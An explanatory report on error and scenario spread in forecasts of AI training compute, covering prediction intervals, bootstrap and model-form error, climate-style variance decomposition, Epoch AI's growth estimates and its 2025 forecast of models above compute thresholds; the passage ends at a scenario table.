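# Scenario spread and fit error in forecasts of AI compute

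## Fitted compute trends and the errors of a forecast

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Many developers do not publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it, often from the model's size and the amount of data it processed. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) use the common approximation C ≈ kNT, where C is compute, N is the number of adjustable parameters, T is the number of training examples, and k is a constant that depends on the architecture. For a language model, T is the number of tokens, or pieces of words. For the transformer networks behind most language models, k is about 6, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

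The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown fairly steadily for more than a decade, by a factor of roughly 4 to 5 each year according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Forecasts of AI compute fit a curve to these past runs and extend it. Regulators want these forecasts because laws such as the EU AI Act place extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP in that Act, and the growth rate determines how many models a fixed threshold will cover in later years. Forecasters of AI progress want them because compute trends follow from hardware economics and so carry a predictive signal, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

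The possible error in an extended curve depends on how precisely the past data determine the curve and on whether the conditions behind past growth will last. Statistical methods are good at measuring the uncertainty in a fit but much less useful for predicting future investment.

### From training runs to a growth rate

Training runs of the early 2010s and the mid-2020s differ in compute by many orders of magnitude. On a linear scale, a chart of them shows a few recent models and a flat line for everything else. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP takes up as much room as the step from 10^25 to 10^26. Growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line, because multiplying compute by the same number every year adds the same amount to its logarithm.

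The fitted trend is the line

log₁₀ C = a + bt,

where t is the date in years. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude a year, and 10^b is the growth factor. A slope of 0.65 means growth of about 4.5x a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Errors convert in the same way: 0.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of two, and 1.0 is a factor of ten, in either direction.

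### Slope and scatter

Such a forecast can be wrong because of error in the slope, the scatter of individual AI models around the line, the choice of line, or a change in the conditions that produced the trend. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* gives much the same list for time-series forecasts in general and explains that the usual intervals cover only the scatter. For exponential smoothing, a common family of forecasting models, nominal 95% intervals may contain the true value only 71% to 87% of the time on data held out from the fit.

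The slope is uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of models. Another sample would have given a somewhat different slope, and the standard error measures that variation. A fitted line always passes through the centre of the data, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point, and the resulting error grows with distance from it. If the slope is off by 0.03 orders of magnitude a year, the line is off by 0.03 orders of magnitude one year from the centre and 0.3 ten years from it.

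Scatter is a separate matter. Even with the slope known exactly, individual models would land above and below the line, because developers differ in their budgets and their aims. Together, slope and scatter give the variance of a prediction from a regression line:

s²(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sxx).

Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, n is the number of models, t is the date of the forecast, t̄ is the average date in the data, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from t̄. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, 1/n for the uncertainty in the line's height at t̄, and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope.

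With the 1, the formula gives a prediction interval, a range for a single new observation; without it, the formula gives a confidence interval, a range for the line itself. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* compares the two using data on skin cancer deaths and latitude. At 40 degrees north, the 95% confidence interval for the average death rate runs from about 145 to 156 per 10 million people, while the prediction interval for one place runs from 111 to 189. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but it doesn't remove the scatter of individual observations around the line. A confidence interval is therefore suitable for forecasting the average size of a frontier model (one of the largest by training compute at its release) in 2030, but forecasting whether a given model will cross 10^25 FLOP requires a prediction interval.

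According to Penn State, the formula holds only within the range of the data, and future dates lie outside that range. It also requires a linear relation and independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance. The error it gives for a forecast therefore assumes that the fitted trend will continue, which is uncertain.

An illustrative example with invented numbers gives a sense of the scale. Suppose ten models, evenly spaced over ten years, scatter around their line by 0.3 orders of magnitude. Sxx is then about 100, and the standard error of the slope is 0.3/√100, or 0.03 orders of magnitude a year. If the slope is 0.65, two standard errors either way give growth of between 3.9x and 5.1x a year. Five years after the last model, and so ten years from the centre of the data, the slope contributes an error of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. The scatter contributes another 0.3. Variances add, so the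 standard error of the prediction is √(0.3² + 0.3²), about 0.42 orders of magnitude or a factor of 2.6. (This ignores the 1/n term, which would raise it to 0.43.)

### When shocks accumulate

In a regression, a model that lands above the line has no bearing on where the next one lands. A random walk with drift rests on a different assumption: each year's value equals last year's value, plus an average growth called the drift, plus a random shock that stays in every later value. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied this model to the logarithm of technology costs. The error of a forecast h years ahead then has two parts. The forecaster has estimated the drift as the average of n yearly changes, each with variance σ², so the estimate has variance σ²/n, and over h years the error in it multiplies by h. On top of that come h new shocks, each with variance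 σ². The total is

σ²(h + h²/n).

*Prediction intervals*, a section of a forecasting textbook, gives the same result in the form of a standard deviation, σ√(h(1 + h/T)), where T is the number of observations.

The forecast variance of a random walk with drift grows faster than that of a regression line, for two reasons. First, the random walk's shocks accumulate each year, while the regression's scatter term stays at s² at every horizon. Second, the drift is harder to estimate than the slope. The drift estimate is the average yearly change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by n. The points in between don't affect it, and its variance falls only as 1/n. The variance of the regression slope falls roughly as 1/n³, because Sxx equals n(n² − 1)/12 for yearly data.

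The table continues the illustrative example, with ten models for the regression and ten yearly changes for the random walk. Although s is a distance from the regression line and σ is the size of a yearly shock, both are 0.3 here, only to make the comparison easy.

| Years after the last data point | Standard error, regression line (orders of magnitude) | Standard error, random walk with drift (orders of magnitude) |
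|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.34 |

One year ahead, the random walk is the slightly more precise of the two because its forecast starts from the latest observation. By year ten, its error is about two and a half times as large.

Farmer and Lafond tested their version by hindcasting, also called backtesting. For each past date, they fitted the model to the five most recent yearly changes and compared its forecast with what followed. Across 53 technologies, this gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The random walk was on average more accurate than a fitted line, especially at short horizons, and the spread of its errors grew much as the theory predicts once they allowed for some correlation between successive shocks. They had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full record.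 A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop, so the test probably makes trend extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is.

These are unit costs, and training compute may behave differently. A new data centre looks like a lasting shock because it raises the limit for every later run, while one unusually small model looks like scatter around a line because it doesn't affect the next. Training compute plausibly combines the two, in which case an interval from a straight-line regression is somewhat too narrow.

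### What a bootstrap interval leaves out

Many forecasters use a bootstrap instead of the formulas. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of course notes, explains that the method starts from a sample of independent draws from a single distribution and resamples it to imitate drawing new samples. For a compute trend, the forecaster draws n models with replacement from the list of n, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster then refits the line, extends it to the target year and records the result. After a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

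An interval made by repeatedly refitting a trend to resampled data includes uncertainty in the line's slope and height. It includes the scatter of individual models around the line only if the forecaster also adds a randomly drawn residual to each result. Without that step, it is a confidence interval for the trend and is too narrow for a single future model. If shocks accumulate, the assumption of independent draws fails. Every round also fits the same kind of curve to data from the same set, so the interval does not cover the chance that a different curve, starting year or rule for picking the models would have been right.

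Model-form error, which comes from choosing the wrong type of curve, can exceed all the error that a fit's interval covers. Bryant and Liu give an example from a neighbouring subject, curves that predict a model's loss (its error on the training task) from its size, data and compute. They refitted each curve to 200 bootstrap samples and tested it on held-back runs that used the most compute. On small language models trained on short stories, the widely used Chinchilla curve had a typical prediction error of 0.167 on a logarithmic scale, with a bootstrap range of 0.134 to 0.222. A rival curve called M4 had an error of 0.331, and its range of 0.287 to 0.412 did not overlap with Chinchilla's. A forecaster who looked only at M4's bootstrap range could not have known that another curve had about half the error.

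The same thing can happen with straight lines. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fit to the last six years of data gives growth of 4x a year and a fit to the last twelve gives 5x. After five years the two forecasts differ by 0.48 orders of magnitude, a factor of three, even though each may have a narrow interval.

Comparing several fitted curves is useful but limited. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the forecast errors of Moore's law, which extrapolates cost over time, with those of Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two curves fitted to the same history is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

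Errors in the compute estimates can also cause forecast errors. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists a mismeasured starting point among the causes of persistent forecast errors. In a random walk, if the estimate for the latest model is twice the true value, the forecast for every later year starts from that doubled level.

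### Scenarios

A curve that describes the past correctly can still give a wrong forecast. The Reserve Bank paper lists changes in the economic system during the forecast period separately from errors in the model of that system. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, similarly distinguish misspecification, where the chosen family of models cannot represent the truth, from domain shift, where the process that generates the data has changed. More data from the old process fixes neither problem. A forecast's interval also may not widen when the process changes, because most methods are calibrated only for new data that resemble the old.

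A scenario handles this by stating the assumption openly. *Forecasting*, a chapter from the same textbook, explains that when a regression uses an outside variable, such as income in a forecast of consumption, the interval ignores the uncertainty in future income, and readers should take it as conditional on the income path the forecaster assumed. A compute trend's only outside variable is the date, so the assumption is easy to miss. Extending the line to 2030 assumes that investment, chip production and whatever else drove the growth will continue as before.

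In one scenario of the illustrative example, compute grows 4.5x a year for five years and ends up 3.27 orders of magnitude higher. In another, it grows 4.5x a year for two years and then, after investment falls, 2x a year for three, and ends up 2.21 orders of magnitude higher. The gap between them is 1.06 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about eleven, compared with a standard error of 0.42 for the fit over the same five years.

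Those two numbers are not yet comparable, since one is a standard error and the other a distance between two stories about the future. The law of total variance puts them on the same footing. Let Y be the logarithm of compute in the target year and S the scenario. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S]).

The term E[Var(Y|S)] is the average, over scenarios, of the variance within each one, and the errors of the fit belong in this term. The term Var(E[Y|S]) is the variance of the scenarios' central forecasts around their common mean. Haußmann and colleagues use the same identity with a model's unknown parameters in place of scenarios.

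Calculating an average or a variance over scenarios requires a probability for each one. If two scenarios have central forecasts a distance d apart, and the slow one has probability p, the variance between scenarios is p(1 − p)d². In the example, d² is about 1.12, and the variance within each scenario is 0.42², or 0.18, if the fit is equally uncertain in both. If the slowdown has a probability of 10%, the variance between scenarios is 0.10 and the total standard deviation is 0.53. At 50%, these rise to 0.28 and 0.68. At zero, only the fit error remains, and the total standard deviation is 0.42. Only p changes between these cases. A forecast that keeps its scenarios separate, as Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of models above compute thresholds does, doesn't require a choice of p, but it can't provide a total standard deviation.

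The total can also be misleading, because if the two scenarios are equally likely, the combined distribution has two peaks. Its mean falls in the dip between them, at a level of compute that is unlikely under either scenario.

### How climate science divides the uncertainty

Climate scientists faced this problem earlier and have an established way of handling it. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, split the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between climate models given the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions.

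They used 45 projections of the twenty-first century, from 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each projection and treated the variance around it as internal variability, which they held constant over time. They measured model uncertainty as the variance across models within each scenario, averaged over the three scenarios, and gave more weight to models that had reproduced recent warming well. They measured scenario uncertainty as the variance of the three scenario averages. They then added the three parts, assuming that the parts do not interact.

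The shares change with the horizon. For the next decade, internal variability makes up 40% to 60% of the total in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominates over almost the whole globe. By the ninth, the emissions scenario is the largest part over much of the globe, although model uncertainty is still larger at high latitudes. The scenario hardly matters for lead times under about 30 years. RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, explains that the scenario share grows late because emissions are far easier to predict for next year than for 50 years ahead, given how much economies, technology and society can change. Hawkins and Sutton (2011), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, later divided up the uncertainty in rainfall projections in a similar way.

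In compute forecasts, scatter corresponds to internal variability and model-form error to model uncertainty, but the timing differs. Temperature responds to emissions with a long delay, so the three scenarios gave nearly identical projections until about 2025. Compute follows investment with a lag of perhaps a few years, the time it takes to fund and build a data centre. In the illustrative example, the scenarios diverge by 0.35 orders of magnitude for each year of slower growth, so the gap between them exceeds the fit error within two years of the break. Scenario spread can therefore already be the main source of uncertainty in a compute forecast for 2030, which happens in temperature projections only late in the century.

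Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that three scenarios are few, that the available models do not span the full range of possibilities, and that each of their estimates is probably a lower bound. They measured how far the projections differ from one another, which need not match how far the projections will differ from what happens. By taking the unweighted variance of three scenario averages, they also gave each scenario a weight of one third, which is a probability judgment, though they do not present it as one.

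### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

People disagree about whether a scenario should have a probability. Farmer and Lafond argue for probabilities in general, because people forecast in order to plan, good plans depend on the odds of different outcomes, and a single number can be dangerous if someone takes it too seriously. Using their method, they put the chance that the price of solar panels would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. A regulator who has to set a compute threshold years ahead needs similar odds. Without some idea of how likely a boom or a stall is, the regulator cannot weigh the harm of catching too many models against the harm of catching too few. When a forecast gives no odds, readers supply their own, often by treating the middle scenario as the forecast.

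Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should spend less effort on precise probabilities, in a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction and review. Defence planners prepare for a Taiwan contingency without first agreeing on its likelihood. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether anyone is ready for it. The report adds that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. It recommends asking conditional questions instead, such as how a different level of investment would change a trajectory.

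Farmer and Lafond could check their probabilities against thousands of past forecasts for dozens of technologies. There have not been dozens of AI investment booms to count, so the probability of a stall has to come largely from judgment. Farmer and Lafond note that judgment can be badly wrong, as when forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Future investment also depends on decisions that governments and companies have yet to make, some of them in response to the forecast itself.

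Evidence is limited, but past technologies give a rough starting point for estimating how often a trend fails, even if training compute is unusual among them. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in those technologies' trends, which are included in their measured errors, were not so large or common that forecasting became useless. A contingency plan does not need a probability, as the RAND report says, but a single interval meant to cover the future does, because its width depends on p. A forecaster who never considered a slowdown has set p to zero. Publishing each scenario's forecast and the chosen weights takes little work, and it lets a reader who disagrees recompute p(1 − p)d² with a different p.

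## Epoch AI's estimates of growth in training compute

The first prominent estimate of growth in training compute was far higher than the current ones. In OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 11x a year. They used data on about 15 well-known systems that had taken a lot of compute for their time. Compute rose by a factor of 300,000 between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system.

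Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years, though they warned that past trends are not enough to predict how long. It ended almost immediately. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Lyzhov, who found that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. A doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by more than 500 in that time.

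Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates for 123 systems, roughly ten times the data. For the 98 models in their fit from 2010 onwards, compute doubled every 5.6 months (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.2). In each bootstrap round they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, so the interval allows for independent errors in the estimates. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), concludes that many earlier analyses, which had relied on OpenAI's figure, were biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two.

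Forecasts of compute are very sensitive to the doubling time. Over five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of about 200,000, compared with about 1,000 if it doubles every six months.

### Why the two estimates differ

More data alone does not explain the gap. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted only the 31 models in their dataset from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a December 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. They suggest that either a single trend slowed after 2017, or large companies started a separate line of much bigger models in late 2015, which OpenAI's fit mixed with ordinary models. They prefer the second explanation, partly because the single trend failed to predict what came after 2017 and partly because they think the big models came from a sharp change in funding. But they are not confident in the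 distinction. They first picked out the big models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice.

Seven of the big models in Epoch AI's data date from the period between AlphaGo Fan, an early version of the Go system, and AlphaZero. A line through these seven gives a doubling time of 3.0 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.5, and accounts for 95% of the variance in the logarithm of compute. Extending the window to early 2022 raises the number of big models to 19 and gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, with an interval of 7.8 to 27.2, which doesn't overlap the first. A forecaster who relied on the first line at the end of 2017 would have projected a growth rate that was far too high, despite the close fit.

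### The 2024 dataset and the definition of the frontier

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if it appears in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, achieves a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance, or has significant use in a product. Training compute for these models grew 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. This is close to the 2022 paper's estimate, which works out at 4.4x a year.

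Epoch AI also fitted a trend to only the models released since February 2022, when the earlier paper came out. The central estimate was again 4.4x a year, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, which compounds over five years to a factor of between 8 and 230,000. This window is about a sixth as long as the full one. A short window avoids assuming that growth in 2012 is informative about growth in 2025, but it covers so few years that the fit is almost useless on its own.

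Notable models include many small ones, so a forecast of the largest runs needs a narrower group. Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Training compute for these models grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 4.9x to 5.7x.

Epoch AI found growth between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, so the choice of ten hardly matters. Changing the type of rule has a much larger effect. The 2022 paper picked out large models by how far they stood above the average of other models from about the same time. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7x a year, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. The two rules are meant to pick out the same group of models over the same years, yet after five years their forecasts differ by a factor of six. Epoch AI prefers the running top 10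 because it is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and closer to what people intuitively mean by the frontier. Those are reasonable grounds, but the rule violates the bootstrap's assumption of independent draws, because whether a model enters the top 10 depends on the models before it.

### Four candidate curves

Epoch AI compared four curves on each group of models:

- The simple exponential is the usual straight-line fit, with one growth rate throughout.
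- The kinked exponential changes its growth rate at a break date but has no jump there.
- The discontinuous exponential can change its growth rate and also jump up or down at the break.
- The hyperbolic curve has a growth rate that keeps rising, so that compute would become infinite at a finite date.

A curve with more parameters always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, supplies one:

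BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. Lower scores are better. A closer fit lowers the score, while each extra parameter raises it by ln n, or about 5.8 points for 333 models. If two curves were equally plausible beforehand, a gap of Δ points gives odds of roughly e^(Δ/2) to 1 for the one with the lower score. A gap of 2 is weak evidence, with odds of less than 3 to 1, and a gap of 10 is strong evidence, with odds of about 150 to 1.

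Epoch AI also used tenfold cross-validation. This splits the data into ten parts, fits the curve to nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats until it has tested the curve on every part. Finally, Epoch AI drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and counted how often each alternative had a lower BIC than the simple exponential.

For notable models, the simple exponential had the lowest BIC by a small margin. The hyperbolic curve's BIC was 2.7 points higher, the kinked curve's was 6.2 points higher and the discontinuous curve's was 9.5 points higher. Cross-validation errors ranged only from 3.24 to 3.28. In the bootstrap, the kinked curve beat the simple one in 42% of samples and the discontinuous curve did so in 46%. Epoch AI kept the simple exponential but said it could not rule out an acceleration.

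Those cross-validation errors are mean squared errors, so they also indicate how widely models scatter around the trend line. If the unit is squared orders of magnitude, a typical notable model lies about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the line, a factor of more than 60. The interval of 3.7x to 4.6x is a confidence interval for the slope and does not include this scatter.

For frontier models, the kinked curve fit clearly better than the simple exponential. With two AlphaGo systems left out, it scored 21 points better and fit better in every bootstrap sample. The break falls in January 2018 (interval October 2016 to August 2019), and growth after it is 4.2x a year (interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed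 large dedicated clusters.

The kinked curve did only slightly better than the simple one in cross-validation, with an error of 0.51 compared with 0.53. Most of the models held out for testing fall between earlier and later models, so cross-validation mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps in past data. Two curves can do this nearly equally well and still diverge when extended into the future.

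The discontinuous curve, which gives recent growth of 4.8x, was less than two points behind the kinked one, too small a gap to choose between them. The tests conflicted for the largest models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The discontinuous curve had a BIC 34 points better than the simple exponential but a worse cross-validation error, 1.50 against 1.37. Epoch AI kept the simple exponential, which is defensible but a matter of judgment.

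### What to do with AlphaGo

Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than any other systems of their time and came just before the 2018 break. Including them makes growth look faster before the break and slower after it. The kinked curve then gives recent growth of 3.3x a year, with an interval of 2.8x to 4.1x. Epoch AI reports this as the best fit with the outliers included, although in its own results the discontinuous curve, which gives about 4.4x, has a BIC six points better.

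Epoch AI argues that the two systems are not typical of modern machine learning, since most of their compute went into simulated games that generated training data. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but it raises the question of what training compute should include. OpenAI's factor of 300,000 implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. A June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's list of notable models gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 200 times less. The lower figure may cover only the network updates and not the simulated games.

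With the lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, rather than every 3.4. Ordinary measurement error could not explain this difference, because Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, and even a factor-of-three error at both ends would have moved the doubling time only to between 2.8 and 4.0 months. So one decision about what to count for one system can account for most of the gap between the 2018 estimate and the later ones. The same decision arises for recent language models, because developers now train many of them partly by reinforcement learning on text that the models generate themselves.

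### Five years ahead

The table extends each frontier fit from the 2024 analysis for five years. The last column is the rounded growth rate raised to the fifth power.

| Curve | AlphaGo Master and Zero | Recent growth a year (90% CI) | Growth factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Left out | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 4,200 (2,800–6,000) |
| Kinked | Left out | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 1,300 (600–2,800) |
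| Discontinuous | Left out | 4.8x (3.8–6.0) | 2,500 (800–7,800) |
| Simple | Included | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 4,200 (2,800–6,000) |
| Kinked | Included | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) | 390 (170–1,200) |
| Discontinuous | Included | 4.4x (3.7–5.3) | 1,600 (700–4,200) |

The simple fit's 90% interval runs from 2,800 to 6,000, or about 0.16 orders of magnitude either side of the middle. The kinked curve, fitted to nearly the same data, gives 1,300, which is about 0.5 orders of magnitude below the simple fit's central forecast, or three times the interval's half-width. With the AlphaGo systems included, the gap between the two fits grows to a full order of magnitude. Model-form error here is several times the reported fit error, even before the forecaster chooses a scenario for investment or chip supply. The real gap between the forecasts would be slightly larger, because a straight line fitted to a trend that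 has bent downwards also starts too high in 2024.

Epoch AI's tests give some grounds for choosing between curves. A forecaster who ran them in 2024 would have dropped the simple exponential for frontier models, which produced the most misleading interval in the table. The forecaster would still have had to choose between the kinked and discontinuous curves, whose forecasts differ by a factor of two, and decide how to treat AlphaGo. The BIC cannot help with the decision about AlphaGo, because it can only compare curves fitted to the same data.

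Measuring only language models can mislead in the other direction, by overstating growth at the frontier. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 77,000-fold in five years. But part of this growth was catching up, because language models had started far below the largest systems in other fields. Epoch AI found that growth for the ten largest language models at each date slowed around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, and was 5.0x a year afterward, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Growth had fallen to roughly the frontier rate once language models had become the frontier.

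Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth and a baseline for the future. This range is a judgment based on several fitted curves and groups of models. It is wider than the interval of the simple frontier fit and mostly below it, which is sensible given the evidence for a slowdown.

### Retrodicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI checked the range by extending it from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, to the two largest models that had compute estimates in 2024. These were OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. The last two columns of the table show the same check using growth rates that Epoch AI fitted only to models released before or around the same time as GPT-3.

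| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | At 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | At 6.9x (frontier models to June 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |

The training compute of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra falls between the values in the 4x and 5x columns. This is a retrodiction rather than a backtest, because the data behind the 4x to 5x range included both models. Projections at those rates should therefore come close to them.

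The columns based on earlier data are the fairer test. Epoch AI calls the resulting range of 3x to 7x reasonably consistent with what happened, and the outcomes fall inside it. But the range for Gemini Ultra covers a factor of 15, and a forecaster interested in the largest models would naturally have picked the frontier rate of 6.9x. That rate overestimates Gemini Ultra's compute by a factor of five. Even the low end of its 90% interval (5.9x to 8.0x) would have given 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, three times too much. Scatter could explain some of the error, but a slope that was too steep is the more likely cause, because the pre-2020 frontier data mostly came from the years before the 2018 break.

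Grok 4, released after the 2024 analysis, allows a small test of the growth rate of 4x to 5x a year. Extending Gemini Ultra's training compute at that rate gives between 4.5 × 10^26 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within that range, though this is only one model.

### Growth estimates since 2025

Epoch AI's newer estimates for the frontier remain close to 5x a year. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a 2025 analysis, gives 4.8x a year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its main research findings gives roughly 5x for frontier language models over the same period, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The November 2026 version of its *Trends in AI* dashboard also gives 5x, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI now counts only the top five models at release as the frontier,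 instead of the top ten, which should make little difference given the 2024 results. Starting in 2020 makes more difference because it avoids the 2018 break, but it also widens the interval. Over five years, growth of 4x to 6x a year compounds to a factor of 1,000 to 7,800.

The June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's page has a headline figure of 4.4x a year for growth in the training compute of all notable models since 2010. The regression on the same page gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, from 428 models. The two numbers probably come from different versions of the data. Compounded over five years, they give growth factors of about 1,600 and 2,300.

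The 4.7x figure is just above the top of the 2024 interval for the same group, which was 3.7x to 4.6x. The rise may be partly real, because the period now includes several very large models from 2025, and partly a result of how models are selected. Epoch AI's newer description of notable models includes any that cost more than a million dollars to develop, which directly brings in expensive recent models. Small recent models are also less likely to qualify through citations, which take years to accumulate. Both effects would steepen the trend line even if the underlying growth had not changed.

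The newest model in the June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data dates from September 2025, and Epoch AI's summary of findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. The absence of such a run from the data could mean that growth has slowed, or that someone has trained such a model without publishing the details. A growth rate fitted to models up to 2025 can't be used to tell which, so a forecast that starts from that rate in late 2026 is already extrapolating over the most recent year.

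## Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of models above compute thresholds

The number of models a compute threshold will cover depends on how fast the largest training runs grow, how many models developers release, and how far most of those models lag behind the largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the compute trend to forecast model counts, mostly for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the one in the EU AI Act. The first model above that level in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If recent trends continue, it forecasts over 200 such models by the start of 2030.

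Epoch AI gives separate results for three scenarios, each with its own 80% band. The scenarios differ in investment, the number of models released and how many developers keep up with the leader. The bands cover uncertainty in the remaining inputs. Among the main forecasts, this is the clearest attempt to separate scenario spread from other errors, though some inputs used to define the scenarios could as easily have been included in the bands, or the reverse.

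The forecast counts notable models that come from a new training run. It does not count variants made by training an existing model further, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built from it, count as one model. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a regulator's count could be higher.

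### From the largest run to a simulated count

Three of the six inputs determine the compute of each year's largest run:

compute = investment × price-performance × duration.

Investment is the purchase cost of the hardware in the computing cluster, including chips, servers, switches and cables. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware achieves during training. This is well below the advertised peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

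Epoch AI's inputs give a rough estimate of the compute used in the largest training run at the start of 2025, which used about $3 billion of hardware. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, cost $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of the server and network. At a middle price of $34,000, $3 billion bought about 88,000 chips. If each chip achieved 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second, 40% of a middle value for its peak, a 100-day run would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

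The fourth input is the distribution of compute across models. Epoch AI took the distances of notable models from the fitted trend for 2010 to 2024 and rescaled them so that the largest run equals 1. In the resulting distribution, a few models are near the top and many use a small fraction of the largest run's compute. A confidence interval for the trend leaves out this scatter, but a count of models above a threshold must include it, because a threshold well below the frontier falls in the middle of the scatter.

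The fifth input is the number of models near the frontier, meaning those with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far. The forecast reshapes the top of the distribution to produce that number without changing the total number of models. That total is the sixth input, and it sets how many models the simulation draws for the year. For example, if the largest run is 10^28 FLOP, the threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 1% of the largest run. If the total is 100 models and 30 of the draws are above 1%, the year adds 30 models to the running count.

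### The three scenarios

The table gives the inputs that differ between scenarios, with the resulting counts in the last row.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest run's cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

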